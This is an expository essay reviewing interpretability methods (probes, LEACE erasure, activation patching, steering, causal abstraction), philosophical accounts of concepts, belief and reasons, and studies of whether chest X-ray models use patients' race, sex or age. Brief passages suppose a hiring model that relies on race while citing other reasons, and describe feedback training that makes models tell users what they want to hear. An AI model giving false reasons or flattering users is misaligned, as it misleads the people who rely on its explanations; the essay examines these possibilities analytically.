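Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by erasure, though six properties are too few to settle whether the two are related. When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which an edit to the final activations cannot affect.

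### What erasure can guarantee

Iterative projection removes many directions and has no natural stopping point. *LEACE* (2023) replaces it with a single formula that changes the activations as little as possible on average while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. Its central theorem is that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activations.

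One half of the theorem is easy to prove. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class's average activations. If men and women have the same average activations, they also have the same average score. The usual loss functions are convex, so predictions that vary around an average have at least as high an average loss as predicting that average every time. A linear score therefore predicts gender no better than a constant does.

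The formula for the edited activations is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the activations over all inputs. The matrix W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the class averages equal. A concept with two values requires removing at most one direction in the rescaled space. The 41 grammatical relations that BERT was tested on would require removing at most 40, whereas iterative projection removed 738.

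Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose that after erasure some activation is 0, 0 and 3 for three men and 1, 1 and 1 for three women. Both averages are 1, but a woman has the higher value in six of the nine possible pairs, so ranking people by this activation gives an AUROC of 0.67. A rule that checks whether the value is exactly 1 separates the groups perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Later layers of a network are not linear and could apply something like the exact-value rule. If they still have access to the property, an unchanged output after linear erasure is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. *LEACE* tries to limit this access by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, although each erasure only protects against linear classifiers.

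Erasure can also remove too much. In the auditor's first sample, where most of the women were nurses, erasing sex would remove some of the information about occupation, and that loss alone might change the repayment scores. Equalising the averages within each occupation would avoid this problem but leave an overall difference between men and women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes erasing an attribute globally from erasing it within each category of the task. Klein, citing Canby and colleagues (2025), notes that an intervention that removes more of the target property tends to disturb more of everything else.

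### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, so nothing has to be removed. The test is whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. Each copied value is within its normal range because it comes from a real input, but the resulting combination may never occur naturally.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes a list of activations for each patch, plus a summary list that it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang ran the model on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object deleted. The remaining object was the same in both images, but copying its middle-layer activations from the two-object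 run into the one-object run changed the answer from one to two. Yet probes could recover the count only weakly from object patches at those layers.

The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes read the count from object patches with over 90 per cent accuracy but patching their activations no longer changed the answer. The count was also readable from the summary list by the middle layers, but copying the list changed the answer only in the final layers. Copying it in the middle layers probably had no effect because the network is still writing new information into the list there, which overrides whatever a researcher inserts.

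The study covers 20 image pairs and a single trained network. The mismatch in the middle layers may be smaller than it looks, because the probes had to distinguish ten possible counts, while patching only had to change the answer from one to two. With three or four objects, patching often failed to restore the full count, so the object patches may encode it only roughly. The finding about the final layers is more certain, and an auditor who probed only those layers would identify patches that no longer affected the answer.

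*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task for which the right method is known. A network reads a string of nested brackets, such as ([{}]), and has to predict which type closes next. To do this, it must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Transformers look up earlier positions through attention, which gives each position a weight. The network put about 98 per cent or more of the weight on the most recent open bracket.

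The activations also carried information about how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were in the nesting structure. Probe predictions correlated with depth at 0.67 and with distance at 0.35. Removing the directions for depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing two directions for distance had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Blocking the attention link to the correct open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4.

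Attention probably does use some of this information, even though the result above suggests that the model doesn't. Attention weights come from comparing a query, computed at the current position, with keys computed at the positions available to attention. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys, the weight on the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The probes were fitted to activations from the network's last block, so removing their directions there may have come too late to have an effect. A claim that a model doesn't use a feature should therefore specify which layer and computation were tested.

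### How often do probes and behaviour come apart?

Researchers sometimes treat a better probe score as a sign that a model is better at the task. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this for grammar in 32 language models. They fitted three kinds of probe to recover which word in a sentence depends on which. They then gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical point and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

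Probe scores explained at most about 5 per cent of the differences in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. For some difficult sentences, Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the probe found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success in finding that link matched the model's success in choosing the right sentence only 40 to 60 per cent of the time. These results are strong evidence against using a grammar probe to rank models, but weaker evidence about whether models use the information the probe reads, because a model could rely on grammar in a form that the probes don't capture, and 32 models are a small sample for detecting a modest relationship.

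Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for the truth of statements. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and split its activations into 16,384 autoencoder features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though this is more than the two or so expected by chance.

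When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that were high in both rankings, 13 to 27 per cent of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing equally many features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The answers remained valid throughout, so the removals had not simply broken the model. The gap is partly expected, because the shared features had been selected partly for their effect on the output. When they ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, removing the shared features changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for the probe-only features and still 1 per cent for random ones. The probe-only features therefore did affect the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features affected them most.

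Information can also influence a model without changing its answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on Qwen3.5-9B answering yes-or-no questions about relations between items. For some types of question, a probe separated those whose right answer was "yes" from the rest with an AUROC of 1.00, yet the model said "yes" almost every time. In problems about which items are in front of or behind others, the model's general leaning towards "yes" measured 1.58, while the part of its output that varied with the right answer measured 0.63. The information pushed the output in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer. An auditor who counted only changed answers would miss this influence. Klein cites research on logical validity by Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) for the broader conclusion that a probe's accuracy need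 not reflect what a model uses.

Other experiments have found that models do use the information that probes read. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews interventions on BERT and finds evidence that it uses the boundaries of relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that steering models towards "plausible" shifted their judgements of validity, and steering towards "valid" shifted their judgements of plausibility. Plausibility had too much influence here, because an argument can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd, as in "All fish can fly, and salmon are fish, so salmon can fly."

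Whether a model uses the information that a probe can read may also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for relations between general and specific concepts in four models. In two Llama models, the directions worked relatively well both for reading the relation and for controlling the model's words. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but the directions had only weak control over the model's words.

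### What a successful steering experiment leaves open

Steering a model along a direction can greatly change its output even if its activations hardly vary along that direction on normal inputs. So if a mortgage model's approvals change when a researcher steers it along a race direction, that alone does not show that race affects its decisions in ordinary operation.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* compares four steering methods on 950 concepts in a small Gemma model. The directions with the largest effects were trained to change the output as desired, and they were nearly perpendicular to the autoencoder features for the same concepts. Part of the mismatch may come from the autoencoder features, given the problems with their labels. Still, a direction that makes a model write about a concept can evidently be quite different from the pattern that appears when the model reads about it.

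The effect of steering also depends on its strength. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) steers a model on stories in which a character may have a false belief about where something is. At strength 4, adding the direction left the model's most likely next token unchanged on 98.7 per cent of prompts, and subtracting it did so on 91.1 per cent. At strength 6, these figures dropped to 10.7 and 58.7 per cent. An experiment at the higher strength would have found large effects, but they might have come from pushing the model into states it never normally reaches.

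The researchers chose the lower strength and then investigated how the steering took effect. They left the steering on but restored the queries of certain attention components to their normal values. This undid part of the shift in the answers, significantly more than comparable control edits did. Such a test gives better reason to think that the steering acted through mechanisms the model normally uses.

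A failed steering attempt is also hard to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) looks for the realisation effect, in which people take different risks after a loss on paper than after a realised loss. The relevant condition was readable from Gemma's activations, but steering along the corresponding direction did not control the model's choices. The model may not use that information, or the researchers may have steered with the wrong direction or at the wrong layer. The paper leaves open whether the result is specific to tasks with numerical answers or to Gemma.

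*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what different kinds of evidence can show about a model's refusals of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable at that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the intervention has an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new ways of tricking the model. It is even harder to establish what would have made the model refuse a particular request that it answered, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same run.

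### Compensation and collateral damage

When researchers disable an attention component, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, so a small drop in performance can understate how much the model normally relies on the disabled component. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of this self-repair varies from input to input.

Hu and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error, taken from neuroscience. Temporarily silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing, which suggests that the region is essential. But after permanent damage to the same region, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing apparently also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the disruption is greater than the region's own contribution to singing.

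Sharma and colleagues found a related difficulty when they trained four networks to match verbs to subjects. In three of them, blocking the attention link from verb to subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth had learned to pass some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers. A researcher who tested only the second layer of that network could have wrongly concluded that the link was unimportant.

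### Can a flexible enough mapping prove anything?

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm, say "find the subject, check whether it is plural, choose the verb", and looks for a map between its variables and the network's activations. The map is good if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same answer. To test the variable for the subject's number, the researcher would replace the part of the activations mapped to "singular" with the part mapped to "plural" and check that the network's verb changes as it does in the algorithm.

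Researchers usually use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Roughly, if the activations differ for every input, a powerful enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and then select activations that lead the network to the required answer. The test then succeeds because the map ran the algorithm. Powerful probes raise the same worry, since a probe may compute the answer itself.

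Requiring linear maps rules out this trick, but it assumes that networks store features as directions. Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how models encode information.

Some interventions are still informative despite the proof. Blocking an attention link in the bracket network requires no learned map, and the collapse in accuracy shows that the network depended on the link. But blocking the link doesn't by itself show what information passes along it. Finding that out again requires some way of matching activations to concepts.

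## Does having a concept entitle a system to use it?

A researcher can show that a model has a feature for some concept, and that its output depends on the feature, without showing what justifies using the concept in that way. Philosophers have long distinguished having a concept from being entitled to use it.

### Questions of fact and questions of right

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A84/B116), Kant took from law the distinction between questions of fact (*quid facti*) and questions of right (*quid juris*). In a dispute over a field, who farms it and how they came to do so are questions of fact, while who is entitled to it is a question of right. Jurists demanded proof on both. For Kant, how we came to have a concept is likewise a question of fact, and what entitles us to use it is a question of right.

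Kant thought that most everyday concepts need no special defence. If someone doubts our right to the concept of a dog, we can point to dogs. He gives fortune and fate as examples of disputed concepts, which one English translation of the *Critique of Pure Reason* calls "usurpatory". People learn the word "fate" as they learn any other word and mostly let each other use it, but neither experience nor reason gives them a clear right to the concept.

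Kant was mainly concerned with concepts such as cause. Experience can show that one kind of event usually follows another, but never that it must. He credited Locke with the first accounts of how experience leads people to their concepts and found such accounts useful, but he denied that they could justify a concept that implies more than experience can show.

A neural network develops a feature during training because the feature reduces its errors on some task. For instance, a language model trained on horoscopes may develop a feature for Scorpio because it helps the model predict the word "intense", which often follows. That is a good reason to use the feature for predicting the text of horoscopes, but no reason to use it for judging anyone's character.

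The comparison with Kant is limited. Kant asked whether certain concepts apply to anything at all. Nobody doubts that the concept of sex applies to a bank's loan applicants, but they may doubt what the bank is entitled to conclude from an applicant's sex.

### Circumstances and consequences

A tradition in the philosophy of language that began with logic studies what people may conclude from a concept. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen described logical words by pairs of rules, one for introducing the word and one for drawing conclusions from it. Someone who knows A and knows B may introduce "A and B", and someone who knows "A and B" may conclude A. Michael Dummett extended the idea to ordinary words. A word has circumstances of application, which are the conditions under which people apply it, and consequences of application, which are what they conclude or do once it applies. The circumstances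 for calling a mushroom "poisonous" might include a laboratory result, and the consequences include not eating it. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, builds on Dummett's account and holds that anyone who uses a concept endorses the step from its circumstances to its consequences.

The rules for using a concept can permit bad inferences. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show this in logic. Its rules let you infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". Anyone can learn these rules quickly, but they let a person infer from "snow is white" that the moon is made of cheese.

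Dummett's example was "Boche", an old slur for Germans. People apply it to someone because he is German, and conclude that he is barbarous and more given to cruelty than other Europeans. A classifier that read passports could pick out the people the word applies to with an AUROC of 1, but that wouldn't make anyone more entitled to the conclusion. Brandom adds that the inference is bad because nobody can defend it as one people ought to accept, not because it goes beyond what was already accepted. Scientists have repeatedly found new ways to measure temperature and new conclusions to draw from it, and this improved the concept.

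Timothy Williamson objects to the idea that understanding a word requires a willingness to draw its inferences. People who aren't bigots find "Boche" offensive because they understand it, and they don't conclude that Germans are cruel. He thinks "Boche" applies to exactly the same people as "German" and conveys the slander in addition to its literal content. If so, the inference to cruelty isn't part of the concept.

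A possible answer comes from Brandom (2018), who holds that understanding an utterance means knowing what the speaker has committed himself to and what would entitle him to that commitment. A listener can know that the speaker is committed to an insult about Germans without sharing the commitment. This explains how a tolerant listener can understand the utterance, but it doesn't address Williamson's claim about where the insult belongs.

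Paul Boghossian considered the principle that if having a concept requires being willing to draw a certain inference, then anyone who has the concept is entitled to draw it. This is attractive for "if", since it is hard to see how someone could understand the word and refuse to conclude B from A and "if A then B". But if having the concept "Boche" requires accepting its inference, the principle would entitle bigots to draw that inference too. Boghossian therefore restricted the principle to concepts that aren't defective, but applying it still requires working out which concepts those are.

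### The step that a feature leaves open

A chatbot might have a feature that is active on messages containing spelling mistakes. A probe, or a list of the messages on which the feature is most active, can show the circumstances that activate it. Interventions can show its consequences. If the chatbot's explanations become longer and more detailed when a researcher erases the feature, then the feature has been simplifying answers to misspelled messages. A researcher could measure the circumstances and consequences exactly and still not know whether a spelling mistake is a good reason to give a simpler answer. The writer may be a chemist with dyslexia, or someone writing in a third language, and may not need a simpler answer.

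The same feature could be harmless in a proofreading tool that underlines the misspelled word. Entitlement therefore depends on whether the circumstances justify the particular consequence, and studying the feature's activity alone cannot establish that. For the chatbot, it would help to know whether people who misspell words prefer simpler explanations. Even if most do, the company would have to consider whether giving simpler explanations to all of them is fair to the rest.

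People who interpret features can add a bad inference of their own when they label them. Suppose a researcher names the spelling feature "careless writer". A manager who sees that label on an employee's messages might hesitate to let the employee handle the accounts. Few managers would hesitate if they knew only that the messages contained spelling mistakes. As with the slur, the label implies a conclusion that nobody has argued for. A plain label such as "misspelled words" is safer because it describes only what makes the feature active.

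### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

The examples so far assume that the feature stands for something. Harding's three criteria for this are information, use and misrepresentation. A probe that succeeds on unseen inputs is enough to meet the first. To test use, Harding proposes changing the activations to reduce what every plausible probe can read, while leaving them otherwise unchanged, and then checking whether the model does worse at its task. The change has to affect every plausible probe because nobody knows how the later layers read the information, if they read it at all.

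Harding includes the misrepresentation criterion because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, BERT has been adapted to judge grammar and wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation only makes sense if some pattern can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

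Correlation alone can't explain how a representation could be wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Someone looks out of the window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. If their mental state means whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night", so it wasn't mistaken. The usual remedy is to appeal to function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even when it fails to, because pumping blood helped ancestral animals with hearts survive. Its thumping sound is a by-product. Similarly, a pattern in a network might have the function of indicating horses because training selected it for that, and it would then be wrong about the cow.

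A commenter on the dialogue doubts that functions are needed and would look at predictions instead. Someone who sees the cow and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is wrong in the ordinary sense. If they instead think the torch is equally likely to show a brown coat or black-and-white patches, their state may just mean "horse, or cow at night".

An auditor might find an "unemployed" feature active on a self-employed plumber's loan application. The label may be wrong because the feature only means "has no employer", or the label may be right and the model mistaken about the plumber. If the model goes on to describe the plumber as having no income, the second explanation is more likely. Changing the label fixes the problem only if the label was wrong.

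### What would make a state a belief?

Saying that the model is wrong about the world in the plumber case sounds like saying it has a false belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to be called one.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on any usable test set "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online". In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that identified true statements with over 80 per cent accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on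 some other negated sentences.

Coherence means that the state is logically consistent and doesn't change when a claim is reworded. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could pass it.

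Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely for practical reasons, because a method that fails outside its training topics is little help with the questions people most want to ask.

Use means that the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief. In one illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. This test is harder to run than the corresponding test for grammar, where a singular subject should clearly lead to a singular verb, because beliefs produce behaviour only together with aims. A model trying to deceive would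 also benefit from true beliefs.

Harding's information criterion corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, and the two accounts largely agree on the use criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant, because any state that represents truth can assign the wrong truth value.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested current models against all four standards using linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on fitting the probes to diverse data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports little exact coherence and treats approximate coherence as the thing to measure. That seems reasonable, since people's beliefs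 aren't perfectly coherent either. The steering results, however, do not by themselves show that the models use these directions in ordinary operation.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) judges belief from outputs alone. It argues that if a model acts on a belief, a single number for the belief's strength should predict the model's answers to many different questions, and it tests this on tasks that include screening for kidney disease. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models, so they examine the models' internals.

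None of the four standards requires a belief to be justified. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones but decided against it, because it is much harder to test what a model ought to believe after reading most of the internet than to test whether it is right. That decision makes sense for finding beliefs, but it means that a state can meet every standard even if the model reached it by a bad inference. For example, a model could correctly believe that a particular German is cruel but have inferred this from his nationality.

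### Causes and reasons

In philosophy, the basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Suppose a juror has heard conclusive evidence that a defendant is guilty, but believes it because of the defendant's tattoos. The belief is true, and the juror could defend it with the evidence. But most philosophers would say the juror isn't justified in holding it, because it isn't based on that evidence.

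On the simplest account, a belief is based on whatever caused it, but not every cause is a reason. In Alvin Plantinga's example, suddenly seeing Sylvia rattles a man so much that he spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't his evidence for it. Defenders of causal accounts reply that the cause has to produce the belief in the right way, but they have found it hard to say what the right way is. Others say that the person must also take the reason to support the belief.

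Keith Lehrer went further and argued that a reason needn't cause the belief at all. He described a lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a tarot reading, and who then finds a complicated but sound proof of it. Without the tarot reading, the proof would never have convinced him. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent because he understands the proof. Critics answer that a belief based on tarot cards isn't knowledge, even if the believer also has a good proof.

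Experiments on whether a model uses a concept test what causes its output, which may differ from its reasons. Steering a model so hard that its activations leave their normal range may change its output without giving it a reason for the change. Even when activations are normal, the cause of an output can differ from the reason the model gives. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and explains its hiring recommendations. It might rely on race or gender while citing something else.

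Suppose a model recommends rejecting a candidate and cites a lack of experience. Even if the candidate does lack experience and that is a good reason for rejection, it may not have influenced the recommendation. Researchers can investigate its influence by changing the candidate's experience, or the relevant features, and checking whether the recommendation changes. Whether a lack of experience justifies rejection depends on the job.

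In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) draw a related distinction between two senses of "rational". In the thin sense, a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the fuller sense, its beliefs and actions must also come from the proper internal states in the proper way. A model that interviewed job candidates and picked excellent ones for bad reasons would be rational only in the thin sense.

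### Can a model have reasons at all?

Sceptics think it is a mistake to look for reasons in a model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that information can be decodable without the model using it in a "normatively appropriate way". They define moral agency as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct, and they warn against attributing it to current systems. They prefer to call a system that pursues goals with some independence an "agentic tool", since people still set its objectives and conditions of use. One speaker in the forum dialogue similarly says that when Wikipedia contains a falsehood, it misrepresents the world only through its readers.

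Brandom's account of concepts gives the sceptics some support. Brandom holds that whoever applies a concept becomes responsible for drawing the consequences of the judgement, finding reasons for it and rejecting whatever is incompatible with it. A language model can produce text that does all of these things. It is much less clear that doing so makes the model responsible, since if it fails to follow through, people complain to the company that runs it.

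Hofweber and colleagues, by contrast, argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models. They accept that something can carry information without having beliefs, as snow does when it holds animal tracks. For them, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Wrongly believing that I am a chef is a mistake, while merely imagining it is not. They argue that a model trained only to continue text has no such states, because a false state that improves its predictions is not defective. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by making truth part of the function of the model's internal states.

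It is unclear how far such training succeeds, because human raters reward answers that seem true to them. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. A state shaped by this training might have pleasing the rater as its standard, in which case a false state that pleased the rater would not be defective.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe two ways in which a model's states could meet the requirement that a concept can be used correctly or incorrectly. Some philosophers require only that other people can assess the use, which they can. Others require the state to have a function, and training could supply one. The paper's example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal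 maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which was an incorrect use of the concept on either account.

These arguments support the claim that models can be right or wrong, but the sceptics deny a stronger claim. A station clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong, but nobody blames the clock. The same holds for the chatbot that gives simpler answers to people who misspell words. If its internal states are subject to norms, researchers can reasonably call the inference from misspelling to simplicity the model's mistake, but the company would still be responsible for justifying the simpler answers to its users.

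## Should a medical model use the race, sex or age it can detect?

A hospital that buys a model to read chest X-rays has to justify what the model does with patients' race, sex and age, so it first has to find out what that is. Researchers have disagreed since 2021 about whether such models use race.

### Networks can read race from an X-ray

Radiologists widely believed that a medical image doesn't reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). The networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

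The team looked for an obvious explanation of how the networks predicted race and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

These networks were trained to predict race, so they show what the images contain, which may differ from what a diagnostic model picks up. *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, also tested a diagnostic model. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race from its last activations, which amounts to a linear probe. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They inferred that diagnostic models probably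 learn cues related to race and base decisions on them, even when race has little to do with the disease.

Gichoya and colleagues similarly wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups, but their study didn't measure such differences. They relied on earlier reports that X-ray models miss more disease in some groups, and added the finding that models can recognise those groups. Together, these findings are a good reason to suspect a link, but the models' ability to recognise the groups may not be what causes the missed disease.

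If the suspicion is right, doctors would struggle to notice the problem by looking at the images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a chest X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images. A linear probe on the model's activations predicted the patients' demographics more accurately than the radiologists did.

### Does a successful probe on a frozen network show use?

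Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that success on the frozen-network test is necessary for showing use but not sufficient. They explained this with a toy problem. A network with two features, x₁ and x₂, learns to tell blue items from orange ones, and a researcher then probes it for whether the items are crosses or circles. There are three scenarios:

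- **A.** Colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour needs only x₁, so the probe for shape fails.
- **B.** Colour and shape both depend on both features, but in different combinations, like the sum and the difference in the earlier two-activation example. The probe succeeds, although shape is irrelevant to colour.
- **C.** Colour and shape go together in the data, and one combination of features predicts both. The network can't answer one question without largely answering the other.

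A successful probe for race on a disease model rules out scenario A but can't distinguish B, which may be harmless, from C, which may be harmful. A failed probe doesn't fully rule out that race affects the disease score. If race raised the score for some Black patients and lowered it for others, the effects could cancel out and a linear probe might find nothing.

Glocker and colleagues then fitted the same kind of probe to networks that could not have learned about race from X-rays. The table shows AUROCs for predicting race on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays.

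| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did as well on the ImageNet network, which was not trained on medical images, as on the disease models. So the probe's success gives no reason to think that learning to detect disease made a network encode race. A disease model might still use racial information that any image network would preserve. But a network trained on disease, sex and race together scored about 0.17 higher on race, which suggests that ordinary disease models retain much less of this information than the images contain.

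Glocker and colleagues next checked how much differences between the test patients contributed to the differences in errors. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and disease rates differed between groups. Such differences alone may cause a model to make different errors on two groups. The researchers therefore resampled the test set, drawing some patients repeatedly and others not at all, until the racial groups matched in size, age and frequency of disease.

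One of the model's outputs is "no finding", meaning that the X-ray looks healthy. Before resampling, the model wrongly gave this label to 23 per cent of the Black patients who had a finding and 20 per cent of the White patients. After resampling, the error rate was 20 per cent for both groups. On a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate fell from 25 to 21 per cent for Black patients and rose from 19 to 20 per cent for White patients. But the gap for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. On CheXpert, the model detected it in 71 per cent of the Black patients who had it and 77 per cent of the White patients before resampling, and in 72 and 78 per cent afterwards.

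Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the model used race to detect effusion, though they couldn't exclude a weak influence. The labels could also have caused the gap between groups. If doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, the model would have learned their mistakes, and resampling couldn't correct them. Resampling can also explain a gap without removing it for actual patients. If a hospital's Black patients really are younger, the model will still wrongly clear a larger share of those who are ill.

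### What a correlation across models can show

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the disease, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They measured how well a linear probe could read the attribute from each model and how much the model's rate of missed illness differed between groups.

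Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Judging by the reported significance levels, each correlation was calculated from about 25 to 35 models rather than all 3,456, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

A correlation of 0.82 means that encoding accounts statistically for about two-thirds of the variation in the gap across models (0.82² ≈ 0.67). Models that encode age more strongly may also rely on it more. Alternatively, some training settings may make a network pick up more of everything, including age and faint signs of disease that are easier to see in some age groups. Encoding and the gap would then rise together even if no model used age. Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode an attribute without using it, but they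 also say they have confirmed that models use demographic shortcuts, which the correlation cannot establish.

Their experiments with training methods are better evidence. One method trains a second model to predict the attribute from the network's activations, and trains the network to make those predictions fail. This reduced the gaps on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of overall accuracy, and of the six methods tested it gave the smallest average gaps at other hospitals. Such training changes more than the encoding of one attribute, so it isn't a clean test of whether the network uses that attribute, but the result would be surprising if the encoding had nothing to do with the gaps.

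The correlation could help a hospital choose between models even without an explanation. A model that treats groups alike on its developers' data may not do so on data from elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR were less fair on outside data. Across 42 tests on outside data, picking the model from which a probe could recover the least about the attribute worked better on average than picking the model with the smallest gap between groups on the developers' data. There is less evidence for race than for age and sex, because only one of the five outside collections records race.

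### Dividing the activations among several concepts

A probe tests one attribute at a time, so it can give a high score to anything that correlates with what the model uses. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a method that considers all the candidate concepts together:

1. Label the test images for every available concept, such as sex, income and body-mass index, and for the outcome the model predicts.
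2. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract what they account for and repeat.
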